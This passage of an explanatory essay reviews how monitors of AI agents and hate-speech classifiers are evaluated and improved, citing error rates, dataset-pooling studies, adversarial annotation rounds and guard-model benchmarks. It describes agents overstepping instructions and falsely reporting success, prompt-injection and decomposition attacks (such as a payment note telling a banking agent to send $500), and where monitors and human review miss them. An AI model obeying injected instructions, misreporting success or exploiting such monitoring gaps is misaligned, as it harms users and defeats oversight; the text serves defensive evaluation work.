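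A monitor can't flag transcripts it doesn't receive, however accurate it is. An earlier search of 141,000 transcripts missed one of the incidents because Anthropic had overlooked a set of transcripts from runs with internet access.

Suppose some kind of misbehaviour occurs in one transcript in 10,000. Finding 31 examples, as many as in the Kenyan sample, would take about 310,000 random transcripts. Finding 100, enough to estimate a miss rate to within about 10 percentage points, would take about a million. At ten minutes per transcript, one person would need more than 80 years of full-time work to read a million transcripts.

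The labels would also have to be extremely accurate. If a judge wrongly labelled one harmless transcript in 1,000 as misbehaviour, there would be about ten false examples for every true one, and most of the monitor's apparent misses would be harmless transcripts it had correctly ignored. Tonneau and colleagues had the same problem on a smaller scale, and the first author rechecked every tweet that even one annotator had called hateful.

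Checking only what a monitor flags takes far less work, but it measures precision and not recall. *Recognizing Explicit and Implicit Hate Speech Using a Weakly Supervised Two-path Bootstrapping* (2017) estimates recall for a collection of 62 million tweets. It multiplies the precision measured on 1,000 labelled flagged tweets by the total number of flags, then divides by the expected number of hateful tweets, assuming a prevalence of 0.6%. If the true prevalence were 0.3%, recall would be twice the estimate. For a new kind of misbehaviour, nobody has a prevalence figure to use in this calculation.

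Developers can instead measure the two error rates on different material. Nearly all real traffic is harmless, so a random sample of it gives a good estimate of the false alarm rate. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) recommends using such a sample to choose a threshold based on how many flags reviewers can handle, because precision and F1 on a benchmark depend on its artificially high share of misuse.

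If a monitor gives only a few distinct scores, there may be no useful threshold that keeps the false alarm rate low enough. For example, if 1% of harmless transcripts get the highest possible score, any threshold that flags anything will have a false alarm rate of at least 1%.

The miss rate then has to be estimated from known or invented bad cases, so the estimate's accuracy depends on how closely those cases resemble the ones that occur in practice. A random sample has an advantage over invented cases because its labellers can find kinds of misbehaviour that nobody thought to invent. *HateDay* showed in this way that political hate had been neglected.

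### Published figures from monitors in use

Anthropic has published both error rates for auto mode, a feature of its coding agent Claude Code in which a classifier decides whether an action can proceed without the user's approval. According to a summary by gu-log (2026), the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real actions. It missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had overstepped its instructions, and 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data. With only 52 examples, the true miss rate for overstepping could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In August 2026, the developer Simon Willison pointed out that, in later figures, auto mode would still have failed to prevent 11% of cases.

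A false alarm rate of 0.4% is lower than that of most abuse detection classifiers. But if one action in 1,000 were bad, only about 17% of blocks would be justified, and if one in 10,000 were bad, only 2% would be. Anthropic reduces this problem by filtering first. Its engineers explain that fixed rules approve most actions, including those that only read files, before the classifier sees them. Bad actions are probably more common among the rest.

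The classifier also works in two stages. The second stage lowered the false alarm rate from 8.5% to 0.4% but raised the miss rate on the synthetic leaks from 1.8% to 5.7%, because each additional filter can discard true cases.

Most of the published figures on monitors that read transcripts after the fact are about how much people review. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) collects the figures from the companies' own reports.

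| | Hate on Twitter (simulated) | Anthropic's internal agents | OpenAI's internal coding agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged or escalated | 1% to 10% | 0.1% to 0.2% | 0.001% to 0.01% |
| Read by people | All of these | About 50 a week, or one in 1 to 2 million | Not reported separately |
| Share of bad cases caught | 20–40% at 1%, mostly 70–90% at 10% | Unknown | Unknown |

Anthropic's monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts a week on its most-used internal platform, and other AI models filter and summarise them before people read a small number. A good ranking could put the few serious cases at the top, so the small number does not prove that the system misses much. But Pistillo and colleagues note that Anthropic had not extensively evaluated the summarising and human review steps.

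How many bad cases reviewers find in a fixed amount of reading depends heavily on how well the cases are ranked. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) compares two ways of detecting runs in which an agent wrongly reports success on a benchmark of customer service tasks. The 10% of runs that a small trained classifier scored highest contained 72% of the false successes. For the best language model judge, the figure was 13%, hardly more than the 10% expected from random selection.

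Half of the runs the classifier selected were false alarms, which implies that about 7% of all runs were false successes. If false successes were a hundred times rarer and the classifier ranked runs equally well, reviewers would find about one in every 200 runs they read.

GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* concludes that outsiders can't yet judge how well companies' monitors work. Anthropic reports how often its monitors flag synthetic attacks, but not how many of those attacks get past the later filters to a human reviewer. OpenAI reports that its monitor flagged every case its employees had noticed, which is weak evidence if employees notice only the obvious ones. GovAI recommends that companies publish the share of activity they monitor, the share of synthetic attacks that reach human reviewers, the share that reviewers escalate, and how long detection takes.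 It also recommends making the synthetic attacks resemble real ones.

Pistillo and colleagues propose a similar test that includes the human reviewers. A company would plant flaws, such as a code change with a hidden backdoor, throughout its agents' work and count how many get past both the monitors and the reviewers. US airport security already tests screeners this way, by projecting images of fake weapons onto their X-ray displays. Reviewers need such tests because people who rarely see a bad case may stop looking closely. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97% of the permission requests they see. This suggests approval can become a habit, although most of the requests are probably harmless.

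## Better training data: pooled datasets and examples written to expose errors

Planted test cases can show how much a monitor misses, but making it miss less requires building it differently. Most of the remedies that abuse researchers have tried change the training data. A remedy should improve performance on posts from a source that contributed nothing to training. Many published gains don't meet this standard, because a test on held-back posts from a dataset used in training is still an in-dataset test. A fair comparison also keeps the amount of training data fixed, since otherwise the gain may come from having more examples.

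### Thirteen Twitter datasets in one

The simplest remedy is to combine existing datasets. In *Robust Hate Speech Detection in Social Media*, Antypas and Camacho-Collados pooled the English tweets from 13 hate speech datasets. They removed near-duplicates and reduced each dataset's categories to "hate" and "not hate". They counted a tweet from an offensive language dataset as hate only if it attacked a group. The pool contained 83,230 tweets, a third of them hateful.

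They then trained five classifiers in three ways: on the single dataset that gave the best overall results, on the whole pool, and on a sample of the pool with as many tweets as that single dataset. Averaged over 12 test sets, macro-F1 was 10 to 14 points higher with the whole pool than with the single dataset, and 3 to 20 points higher with the sample. But the classifiers trained on the pool or the sample had seen tweets from all 12 of these datasets during training, while the others had seen tweets from only one.

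On the dataset of pandemic-era prejudice against East Asians, four classifiers based on language models scored 10 to 20 when trained on one other dataset, and 49 to 68 when trained on the whole pool, which included about 3,000 tweets from the same collection. A rule that flags everything would also score 49, because 746 of the 767 test tweets are hateful.

To test on data from outside all 13 datasets, Antypas and Camacho-Collados collected tweets from International Women's Day and the International Day Against Homophobia, Transphobia and Biphobia in 2022. The macro-F1 scores on these tweets were as follows.

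| Classifier | Best single dataset | Pooled sample of the same size | Whole pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERTweet | 58.6 | 69.2 | 61.0 |
| TimeLMs (RoBERTa trained further on tweets) | 59.3 | 70.6 | 63.7 |
| RoBERTa | 53.8 | 78.3 | 56.2 |
| BERT | 50.7 | 60.9 | 50.7 |
| Support vector machine | 51.8 | 59.3 | 46.7 |

When training sets were the same size, pooling raised scores by 8 to 25 points. Training on the whole pool worked much worse than training on the small samples, although the pool was 11 to 51 times as large. Class balance may explain this. Half the tweets in the small samples were hateful, compared with 29% of the whole pool's training tweets and 12% to 33% of those in the single datasets. A classifier trained on little hate tends to flag too little, and a rule that flagged nothing would score 47 on this test, about the same as the support vector machine trained on the whole pool.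 Separating the effect of variety from that of balance would have required balancing the single datasets too.

The test set also has only 171 tweets, 20 of them hateful, and one person labelled them all. Catching one more hateful tweet raises macro-F1 by about 2 points, so a 10-point gain could come from about five tweets. All five classifiers improved, which makes pure luck less likely, but they were tested on the same tweets, so their results aren't independent.

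### One model with a separate output for each definition

When Antypas and Camacho-Collados merged the labels, they mixed tweets that different teams had labelled under different rules. Yuan and Rizoiu (2022), in *Detect Hate Speech in Unseen Domains using Multi-Task Learning*, kept the definitions apart. They gave a single BERT model several "heads", small networks that each predict the labels of one dataset. Training minimises the sum of the heads' errors:

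total loss = *L*₁ + *L*₂ + … + *L*ₙ

Each head can learn its own dataset's definition of hate, while the shared BERT model has to represent posts in a way that is useful to all the heads. A new dataset has no head of its own, so the researchers froze the shared model and trained one more head on all the training datasets, with labels reduced to "harmful" and "harmless".

They used eight public datasets and a new collection of tweets by American public figures. They tested on each dataset in turn after training on the other eight. For comparison, they trained a classifier on each dataset alone. The two middle columns of the table give the average and the best result of the eight single-dataset classifiers.

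| Dataset left out | Average single dataset | Best single dataset | Multi-task, other eight datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson (Twitter) | 52.9 | 63.5 | 68.2 |
| Waseem and Hovy (Twitter) | 51.9 | 60.5 | 38.0 |
| Reddit | 57.6 | 83.8 | 84.6 |
| Gab, a far-right platform | 61.7 | 80.8 | 87.4 |
| Fox News comments | 52.0 | 57.4 | 61.5 |
| Stormfront, a neo-Nazi forum | 49.1 | 56.5 | 68.3 |
| Mandl (Twitter) | 50.7 | 59.6 | 53.1 |
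| Basile (Twitter) | 54.0 | 58.6 | 64.5 |
| Public figures (Twitter) | 50.4 | 56.6 | 61.8 |
| Average | 53.4 | 64.1 | 65.3 |

Multi-task training beat a single dataset picked at random by 12 points on average, but it beat the dataset that transferred best by only 1. A developer can't know which dataset will transfer best to new posts, so the larger figure is closer to the practical benefit. A developer who always used the public figures dataset, the best all-round source, would have averaged 59.5 on the other eight datasets, 6 points less than the multi-task classifier.

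More training data may account for some of this, because the multi-task classifier was trained on eight datasets and the others on one each. When Yuan and Rizoiu added other datasets to a target dataset's own training data, most of the improvement came from the first five. The Reddit and Gab data were also less new to the classifier than the results suggest. The same team built both datasets with the same keywords, so when one was left out, the classifier still trained on a similar one. A classifier trained on Gab alone scored within a point of the multi-task classifier on Reddit.

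Pooling lowered scores sharply on the Waseem and Hovy tweets. Yuan and Rizoiu report scores of 38.0 and 50.0 in two comparisons, against 60.5 for the best single dataset. They suggest that these tweets follow such peculiar labelling rules that a more general idea of hate hurts performance. If so, part of the loss comes from disagreement about labels, which no improvement in the classifier would remove.

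Building the public figures dataset also provided a rough test on natural traffic. The researchers ran a multi-task classifier, trained on the eight public datasets, over 305,235 tweets. It flagged about 10,000, which the researchers sent to crowdworkers along with an equal number of unflagged tweets. The workers found only 2,364 abusive or hateful tweets in the two groups together, so at least three-quarters of the flags were false alarms by their standard. However, the workers often disagreed with one another, and ties counted as abusive.

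Pooling did not remove shortcuts either. After Yuan and Rizoiu added the public figures' tweets to the training data, the classifier still flagged many tweets by a member of Congress who often writes about Islam. They suspect it confused mentions of Muslims with hatred of them.

### More pretraining on text from banned communities

A developer can also expose a model to abusive language without labelling any of it. For *HateBERT*, Caselli, Basile and colleagues (2021) took about 1.5 million messages from communities that Reddit had banned for offensive, abusive or hateful content. They continued training BERT on these messages using its original task of guessing missing words. To complete "women are", ordinary BERT predicted words such as "excluded" and "encouraged", while HateBERT predicted insults.

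The researchers then fine-tuned both models on three labelled datasets. HateBERT scored higher on all three in-dataset tests, by 0.6, 3.8 and 3.6 points of macro-F1. Two of the datasets, OffensEval and AbusEval, contain the same tweets with different labels, so only transfers to or from the third, the Basile tweets, involve unfamiliar data.

| Trained on | Tested on | BERT | HateBERT |
|---|---|---|---|
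| OffensEval | Basile | 54.5 | 54.7 |
| AbusEval | Basile | 61.1 | 62.4 |
| Basile | OffensEval | 57.2 | 54.3 |
| Basile | AbusEval | 59.0 | 55.5 |

Caselli and colleagues conclude that HateBERT transfers better than ordinary BERT, especially from broad definitions of abuse to narrow ones. It did better in the first two rows, but by 1.3 points at most, and it did about 3 points worse in the other two. On average it scored 1.2 points lower than BERT. HateBERT's extra training would have looked worthwhile if it had been tested only within datasets. The researchers also acknowledge that the data for this training was biased towards one community, r/fatpeoplehate.

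In their results, BERT trained on the Basile collection's own training tweets scored only 48.0 on its test tweets, while the classifier trained on AbusEval scored 61.1. Yuan and Rizoiu split the same collection at random and scored 75.3 with multi-task training that included it. The official test tweets therefore probably differ systematically from the training tweets, and a random split hides the difference.

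### Testing one ability at a time

Pooling can't supply examples that all the datasets lack. *HateCheck* borrows functional testing from software engineering to find out what classifiers trained on such datasets get wrong. A functional test checks one ability of a system by giving it inputs whose correct outputs are known.

The researchers listed 59 abilities to test, drawing on earlier research and interviews with 21 employees of organisations that deal with online hate. They kept the 29 for which people could agree on the right label, which ruled out hateful jokes, for instance. Of the 29 resulting tests, 18 each cover a particular form of hate, and 11 contain harmless posts that closely resemble hateful ones. Most of the 3,728 posts come from templates filled in with the names of seven groups, including women, Muslims and disabled people.

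The table gives the share of correct answers on five tests. The two BERT classifiers had trained on the Davidson and Founta tweets.

| Test | Correct label | BERT (Davidson) | BERT (Founta) | Perspective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate that includes swearing | Hateful | 83% | 73% | 100% |
| Swearing without hate | Harmless | 99% | 100% | 98% |
| Hate with spaces between letters | Hateful | 44% | 38% | 74% |
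| Negated hate | Harmless | 13% | 12% | 4% |
| Objections that quote hate | Harmless | 27% | 33% | 16% |
| All 29 tests | | 63% | 60% | 77% |

All three classifiers could tell hateful swearing from harmless swearing. But they flagged nearly every sentence like "No Muslim deserves to die", apparently because the threatening words affected their output and the "No" did not. They also flagged most posts that quoted hate in order to condemn it. Both BERT classifiers did worse overall than flagging every post, which would be right 69% of the time. The one trained on the Davidson tweets correctly labelled only 35% of the template posts about women, compared with 69% to 74% for the other groups, although the posts differed only in the group named.

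A good result on one test can be misleading. A fourth classifier, SiftNinja, correctly left 96% of the negated sentences unflagged, but it flagged so little that it also missed 91% of the hateful posts. *HateCheck* warns that passing a test shows only that a classifier lacks one particular weakness. High scores on the whole suite don't guarantee good performance on real posts either. In *HateDay*, the classifiers that did very well on the suite did very poorly on random tweets. *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) extends the approach to ten more languages.

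### Four rounds of trying to fool the classifier

A developer can turn such weaknesses into training data. For *Learning from the Worst*, Vidgen, Thrush and colleagues (2020) hired 20 annotators to write posts that a classifier would label wrongly. They then retrained the classifier on those posts and had the annotators try to fool the new version. The process ran for four rounds of about 10,000 posts each.

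From the second round on, half of the posts were contrasts. Annotators made each one by changing an existing post just enough to reverse its correct label, for example by replacing "black people" with "the local council" as the target. A classifier can't label both posts correctly by relying on the words they share. The Qwen Team's paired requests about bombs and cakes use the same idea.

| Round | Training data of the classifier under attack | What the annotators wrote | Share misclassified |
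|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 public datasets | Posts of their own invention | 54.7% |
| 2 | The same, plus round 1 | Posts aimed at a list of known weaknesses, and contrasts | 34.3% |
| 3 | The same, plus round 2 | Posts inspired by real online hate, and contrasts | 27.8% |
| 4 | The same, plus round 3 | As in round 3, with a target group assigned to each annotator | 27.7% |

The first classifier had trained on a pool of about 469,000 posts, far larger than Antypas and Camacho-Collados's, and annotators still fooled it more than half the time. The later fall in error rates is hard to interpret. Annotators got better at fooling classifiers, which hides some of the improvement, but they wrote the contrasts without seeing the classifier's output, which probably made those posts less effective at fooling it than posts written with live feedback. For some kinds of hate, the error rate did not fall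 between rounds 2 and 4. It stayed at 18% for threats, and for "animosity" (subtle or implicit abuse) it was 40%, 54% and 44%.

A fixed test set gives a clearer comparison. Vidgen and colleagues tested every version of the classifier on the same held-back posts from round 4 and trained classifiers on single rounds.

| Training data | New posts in training (approx.) | Macro-F1 on round 4 posts |
|---|---|---|
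| 11 public datasets | None | 60.9 |
| Public datasets and round 1 | 9,000 | 60.9 |
| Public datasets and rounds 1–2 | 17,000 | 74.8 |
| Public datasets and rounds 1–3 | 25,000 | 76.0 |
| Round 1 only | 9,000 | 52.4 |
| Round 2 only | 8,000 | 74.9 |
| Round 3 only | 8,000 | 73.2 |
| Round 4 only | 8,000 | 69.6 |

Almost all the improvement came from round 2. Training on its 8,000 posts raised the score 14 points more than training on the 469,000 public posts, and 22 points more than training on a similar number of posts from round 1. It even worked better than using round 4's own training posts. The kind of example evidently mattered much more than the number of examples.

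In round 2, unlike round 1, annotators had a list of known weaknesses to aim at, and half the posts were contrasts. Half the posts were hateful, compared with 65% in round 1. Vidgen and colleagues did not test these changes separately. The comparison is still a useful warning for people who write attacks on AI monitors, because round 1, in which annotators relied on their own ingenuity, did not improve the classifier's performance on later attacks.

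The 14-point gain probably overstates the benefit for other data. Half of the round 4 posts are contrasts too, and classifiers trained on contrasts tend to do well on other contrasts. *How Does Counterfactually Augmented Data Impact Models for Social Computing Constructs?* (2021) excluded contrasts from all its test sets for this reason. The rounds also shared guidelines and many annotators, whose habits a classifier can learn. In round 2, Vidgen and colleagues found that performance dropped substantially when they tested on posts from annotators absent from training. After that, they took about half of each test set from such annotators.

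Vidgen and colleagues also used HateCheck as an outside test, and accuracy rose from 60% for the first classifier to 95% for the last. But HateCheck is not fully independent of the training data. Vidgen and Waseem worked on both projects, and the weaknesses that annotators targeted in round 2 closely resemble those HateCheck tests for. Vidgen and colleagues acknowledge this, and found 21 posts that are identical in both datasets if capitalization and punctuation are ignored.

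The method is expensive. The 20 annotators worked flexible hours over four months for £16 an hour. Other annotators checked every post in round 1. From round 2 on, they checked every contrast and every original post that had fooled the classifier. Even so, some posts in round 2 were unrealistic, and others repeated a single sentence with only the target group changed. The team had to ban such templates because they are too easy for a classifier to learn.

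### Contrasts tested on real tweets

In *Counterfactually Augmented Data and Unintended Bias*, Sen, Samory and colleagues (2022) checked whether contrasts help with ordinary posts as well as with posts written for a test. They trained one BERT classifier only on original posts from the Vidgen dataset and another on an equal mix of originals and contrasts, apparently with the same total number of posts. They tested both on HateCheck and on tweets from the Basile collection that mention a social group or contain a slur.

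| Test | Measure | Originals only | Half contrasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real tweets | Macro-F1 | 60 | 65 |
| Real tweets | Miss rate | 44% | 24% |
| Real tweets | False alarm rate | 36% | 43% |
| HateCheck | Macro-F1 | 67 | 88 |
| HateCheck | Miss rate | 35% | 13% |
| HateCheck | False alarm rate | 24% | 8% |

Contrasts helped on real tweets, but only a quarter as much as on HateCheck. Average accuracy over the two classes rose from 60% to 66.5%, so the gain did not come only from flagging more tweets. But the false alarm rate on real tweets, already high, rose further, while on HateCheck it fell by two-thirds. Someone who had tested only on HateCheck would have wrongly expected fewer false alarms in use.

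The same happened with sexism, for which Sen and colleagues used different training data. On real tweets containing gendered words, macro-F1 rose from 57 to 65 and the miss rate fell from 64% to 33%, but the false alarm rate rose from 16% to 37%. False alarms may increase less in ordinary traffic, because these tweets are harder than average for a classifier that overreacts to group names.

If annotators create contrasting examples mostly by replacing the name of a group, the classifier learns that the name makes a post hateful, and then flags people who are only describing their own identity. Sen and colleagues found that these edits tended to produce the most false alarms, and they recommend mixing them with other kinds, such as adding a negation.

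This experiment measures the value of contrasts, not the whole four-round process, because even the "originals only" classifier was trained on posts that people wrote to fool a model. Neither Sen and colleagues nor Vidgen and colleagues tested whether training on such posts works better on real traffic than training on an equal number of ordinary ones.

### Changing the training method

Contrasting examples teach a classifier cause and effect by showing whether changing one part of a post, and nothing else, changes the correct label. Other researchers have kept the examples unchanged and modified the training procedure, to stop a classifier from relying on misleading words or to adapt it to a new source.

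Bose and colleagues found that their penalties on suspicious words helped slightly on unseen datasets, while general methods of domain adaptation, which try to make a model treat posts from the old and new sources alike, lowered scores. Jin and colleagues found that deleting topic words also lowered scores on later posts.

Some training methods aim to make classifiers fairer. *Hate Speech Detection and Racial Bias Mitigation in Social Media* (2020) introduces a correction for bias inherited from the training set and tests it on new tweets in African-American English and Standard American English. Although the test uses outside data, it measures whether a classifier treats two groups of writers fairly, so a classifier could improve on it without getting better at detecting unfamiliar hate.

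The table compares how each remedy affects macro-F1 on data from outside the training sources, except for deleting topic words, which was tested on data from a later period.

| Remedy | Compared with | Change in points | Same amount of labelled training data? | Needs posts from the target? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, balanced sample of pooled datasets | Best single dataset | +8 to +25, on 171 tweets | Yes | No |
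| Multi-task training | Average single dataset | +12 on average | No | No |
| Multi-task training | Best single dataset | +1 on average, from −22 to +12 | No | No |
| More pretraining on abusive text | Ordinary BERT | −1 on average, from −4 to +1 | Yes | No |
| Contrasts | Original posts only | +5 for hate, +8 for sexism | Apparently | No |
| Penalties on suspicious words | The same model without them | About +2 | Yes | Yes |
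| General domain adaptation | The same model without it | −3 to −4 | Yes | Yes |
| Deleting topic words | The same model without it | −3 | Yes | No |

Pooling datasets and adding contrasting examples have the best record, and neither needs examples from the target, so a monitor's developer could use both before a new kind of misbehaviour appears. The evidence is stronger for contrasting examples, which improved detection of both hate and sexism in tests on over a thousand real tweets each, but also increased false alarms. The evidence for pooling is broader but less controlled. Its largest gain comes from a tiny test, and the leave-one-dataset-out results don't separate the effect of more varied data from the effect of more data.

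Neither remedy comes close to closing the gap. On the Basile tweets, training on the best single dataset gave a score of 58.6. Multi-task training on the other eight datasets raised the score to 64.5, and adding training tweets from the Basile collection raised it to 75.3. The other eight datasets therefore provided about a third of the total improvement.

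## Giving a language model a written definition instead of training examples

Pooling training data still left most of the gap on an unfamiliar dataset. Another approach, which many AI monitors already use, is to give a general-purpose language model a written definition of abuse or misbehaviour instead of training examples. Such a monitor isn't trained on one team's tweets, so it can't learn from them that "football" is a sign of sexism. If such shortcuts were the only cause of the gap, a prompted model should do about equally well on every dataset.

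### Scores still vary between datasets

Melis, Lapesa and Assenmacher (2025), in *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions*, tested three small open models on HateCheck, on the posts that Vidgen and colleagues' annotators wrote to fool a classifier, and on real posts from several social media platforms. In each sample, 68% of the posts were hateful, so prevalence can't explain any difference in scores. The table shows macro-F1 with no definition of hate speech in the prompt, and with the definition used by the dataset's builders.

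| Model | HateCheck | Posts written to fool a classifier | Real posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 84.8 → 76.7 | 72.1 → 73.9 | 75.9 → 74.2 |
| Mistral-7B | 78.6 → 75.1 | 56.1 → 53.8 | 79.1 → 77.1 |
| Flan-T5-XL | 72.2 → 76.0 | 61.0 → 62.4 | 74.2 → 74.8 |

Without a definition, each model's best and worst scores were 13 to 23 points apart. Adding the right definition raised the score in only four of the nine cases.

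These results allow a rough comparison with classifiers trained on other datasets. Vidgen and colleagues' classifier, trained on 11 public datasets, scored 60.9 on the last round of posts written to fool it. On a sample from all the rounds, Llama-3 scored higher than that, Flan-T5 scored about the same, and Mistral scored lower. Small prompted models mostly did worse than trained classifiers in *HateDay* too.

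*xList-Hate* offers a more direct comparison. It gives a language model a checklist of ten yes-or-no questions about each post, such as whether the post targets a protected group. A small decision tree, trained on one dataset, turns the answers into a label. Fine-tuned classifiers usually scored higher than the checklist on the dataset they were trained on, but their scores dropped more on other datasets. In several comparisons, though not all, the checklist matched or beat them on the new dataset.

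Larger models are also much less accurate on some datasets than on others. *On the Limits of LLM Adaptability* (Casanova, Kocielnik and Alvarez, 2026) tested nine models, including DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o-mini, on five datasets of toxic or hateful posts. The odds of a correct answer were about 14 times as high on gaming chat as on forum comments. The models differed less from one another, with average accuracies between 77% and 83% when the prompt gave only the name of the category.

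Newer models label nearly all of HateCheck correctly. In *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, Wang and Song (2026) ran four recent Chinese models on it in September 2026, and the models' accuracy, averaged over the two classes, was 95% to 97%. The BERT classifiers in the original study labelled 60% to 63% of the posts correctly. However, HateCheck has been public for years, and the new models may have seen it in training, as Melis and colleagues suspect Llama-3 did.

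Models with similar overall scores can also disagree about particular posts. HateCheck repeats the same 325 hateful sentences for seven target groups, changing only the group. In the versions about women, one of the four models, Hy4 Preview, missed 30 and another, MiniMax M3.1 Flash, missed two. The two models therefore disagreed on at least 28 of these sentences, although their overall scores were less than a point apart. MiniMax, however, wrongly flagged 27 of 173 posts that quoted hate in order to object to it, sometimes while noting in its explanation that the words were a quotation.

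### Changing the definition and watching the decisions

A written definition is useful only if the model follows it. To check this, Casanova and colleagues gave the nine models definitions from the wrong dataset. With narrow definitions, which require an attack on a protected group, the share of posts the models flagged was 7 to 12 percentage points too low. With broad definitions of toxicity, it was 9 to 13 points too high, so the models evidently took account of the wording.

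But the effect on accuracy was small. Average accuracy was 80.3% with no definition, 82.0% with the right one and 80.0% with a wrong one. One of the wrong definitions did slightly better than the right one, at 82.6%. Better prompts, including ones with examples, corrected only 34.8% of the models' initial errors. They corrected 21% of the errors in which a model had been more than 90% confident.

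The models' stated confidence averaged 85% to 91% whether the definition was right or wrong, so an operator can't use it to detect a badly written policy. Asking a model to explain the concept in its own words may help, and doesn't require labelled cases. Casanova and colleagues did this and measured how similar each explanation was to the dataset's definition. Models with closer explanations tended to be more accurate on that dataset, but the correlation was 0.41 after allowing for differences between datasets, which is too weak for this check to replace a test on labelled cases.

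Wang and Song changed the definition in a more controlled setting, using sentences that differed only in the group they named. For each group, they compared a model's miss rate on hateful sentences with its average miss rate on the same sentences about the other six groups. Without a definition, the miss rate for sentences about women was higher than that average by 8.3 percentage points for Hy4 and 4.4 points for DeepSeek Flash. The models often described the hostility in the sentences they missed as personal dislike of an individual, but usually described it as an attack on a protected group when the same sentence named another group.

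The researchers then added HateCheck's own definition, which lists sex as a protected characteristic. The gaps shrank to 6.7 and 2.6 points, but both changes were small enough to be due to chance. Even with the definition in its prompt, DeepSeek Flash did not flag a threat to murder "that woman" as hate speech, though it flagged the same threat against each of the other six groups.

The definition had a clearer effect where it left something out. It mentions national and ethnic origin but not immigration status, although HateCheck classes hatred of immigrants as hate and includes tests for it. With the definition in the prompt, Hy4 missed 13 sentences about immigrants that it had caught before. Its stated reason was that the definition did not list immigrants. Wang and Song conclude that models follow omissions from a list more strictly than inclusions. Only one of the four models showed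 this clearly, but it suggests that a model given a list of examples may miss similar cases that the list omits.

Wording aimed at a known error can reduce that error. Melis and colleagues added a sentence to the definition saying that attacks on someone's personality, ideas or opinions are not hate speech. Mistral's error rate on harmless posts that resemble hate was 23% with this exception, compared with 35% without any definition. But the exception lowered the model's overall score on HateCheck from 76.9 to 76.0.

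### Guard models with fixed lists and with supplied policies

Only some guard models let users change the definition. Qwen3Guard learned nine categories in training, and users can't add another by writing a definition. Other guards accept a written policy each time they run. *OwlSight* (2026), which introduces a monitor for models' written reasoning, lists OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard (released in October 2025), Google's ShieldGemma and Meta's Llama Guard 4 among these. *DynaGuard* (2025) introduces a guard trained, partly on synthetic data, to apply whatever policy its user writes.

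The verdict can depend on the exact wording of a rule. *AdaGuard* (2026) gives the example of an agent that tries a forbidden operation and fails. The agent has broken a rule against attempting the operation but not one against completing it.

Researchers can test whether a guard uses the policy by keeping the material fixed and changing the rules. *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026) does this with images, pairing each one with policies that require opposite decisions. *LPG* (Li, Zhao and Xiao, 2026) does it with text, deleting from the policy only the rule that each unsafe case broke, so that the correct verdict becomes "safe".

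| Model | Verdict correctly changed to safe |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, general-purpose | 64% |
| Qwen3-4B with written reasoning | 82% |
| DynaGuard-8B, trained to apply supplied policies | 36% |

DynaGuard, the specialised guard, did worst. Apparently, it often reacted to content that looked harmful, whether or not a rule prohibited it. Li and colleagues were introducing a rival guard, and some cases may still have broken one of the remaining rules, but that would have affected all three models. Shuffling the rules also lowered DynaGuard's accuracy from 82% to 74%, while Qwen3-4B with written reasoning stayed at about 77%.

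With no policy, the same three models labelled almost everything safe. For a new kind of misbehaviour, this is the more worrying result, because it suggests that such a guard will flag little without a rule.

*PolicyMem* (2026) reports good detection under unfamiliar policies. It applies the leave-one-dataset-out design to policies, training a guard on four of five lists of prohibited content, testing it on the fifth, and repeating this with each list held out in turn. But safety policies tend to prohibit many of the same things, such as violence and self-harm, so a held-out list may contain few new kinds of harm.

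### An attack that no category described

*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* tested guards on two kinds of attack that their categories actually left out. Its benchmark contains about 6,200 transcripts of AI agents at work. In a decomposition attack, the user splits a harmful goal into steps that each look innocent. In a prompt injection, an email, web page or other tool result contains a malicious instruction, and the agent obeys it as if the user had given it.

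The guards' categories describe harmful content, and none describes an agent following an instruction its user never gave. The researchers compared the guards with Gemma 4, a general-purpose model that received only written instructions.

| Monitor | AUC, decomposition | AUC, injection | Attacks caught, decomposition | Attacks caught, injection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4, own categories | 0.913 | 0.803 | 83% | 49% |
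| Llama Guard 4, supplied policy | 0.928 | 0.802 | 89% | 52% |
| Qwen3Guard | 0.897 | 0.634 | 69% | 24% |
| Gemma 4, asked about the requests | 0.961 | 0.521 | 98% | No usable threshold |
| Gemma 4, asked about the agent's action | 0.953 | 0.985 | 95% | Over 99% |

The last two columns allow a false alarm rate of up to 10%, which is far too high for most live traffic. With a limit of 2%, Gemma 4 had no usable threshold in five of the six combinations of main prompt and attack.

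All the guards did worse on injection. The transcript format doesn't explain this, because presenting the transcripts differently changed AUC by at most 0.02. Giving Llama Guard 4 the benchmark's own policy helped a little on decomposition and not at all on injection. But the policy apparently had no rule about injection either, so this result doesn't show that supplied policies can't cover it.

The largest difference in the table is between two prompts for the same model. To see how the first prompt fails, suppose a user asks a banking agent to summarise last month's payments, and the note on one payment says to send $500 to an unknown account. In one transcript the agent sends the money, and in another it ignores the note and writes the summary. The first prompt asks how malicious the requests in the conversation are, taken together. The injected note is malicious, so it counts. Such prompts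 come from work on decomposition attacks, in which the user is the attacker and the agent goes along. In the injection test, however, the harmless transcripts also contain the malicious note. The monitor therefore gives both transcripts a high score, which correctly answers the question in the prompt.

The second prompt asks about the agent's latest action, and only the first agent did anything wrong. Asking the right question still matters with a stronger model. GPT-5.6 Luna, a recent OpenAI model, had an AUC of 0.610 on injection with the first prompt and 0.976 with the second.

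Refusals caused a similar error. When an agent refused to continue a decomposition attack because the steps looked like fraud, Gemma 4 with the first prompt gave the refusal a suspicion score of 9.3 out of 10.

Adding detail to a prompt did not help in the same way. A short prompt from earlier work, which asks for the probability that the stream of requests is malicious, had an AUC of 0.945 on decomposition and 0.511 on injection. A version with a list of harm categories scored 0.937 and 0.504. Versions with eight worked examples of decomposition did worse even on that attack, scoring 0.839 and 0.907. Asking about the agent's latest action instead of the stream of requests raised the AUC on injection to 0.852.

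Gemma 4 wrote most of the text in these transcripts, which may make them easier or more uniform than real ones. The researchers also knew about both attacks when they wrote the better prompt, so its score of 0.985 doesn't show how well it would do on a third kind of attack that nobody had anticipated.

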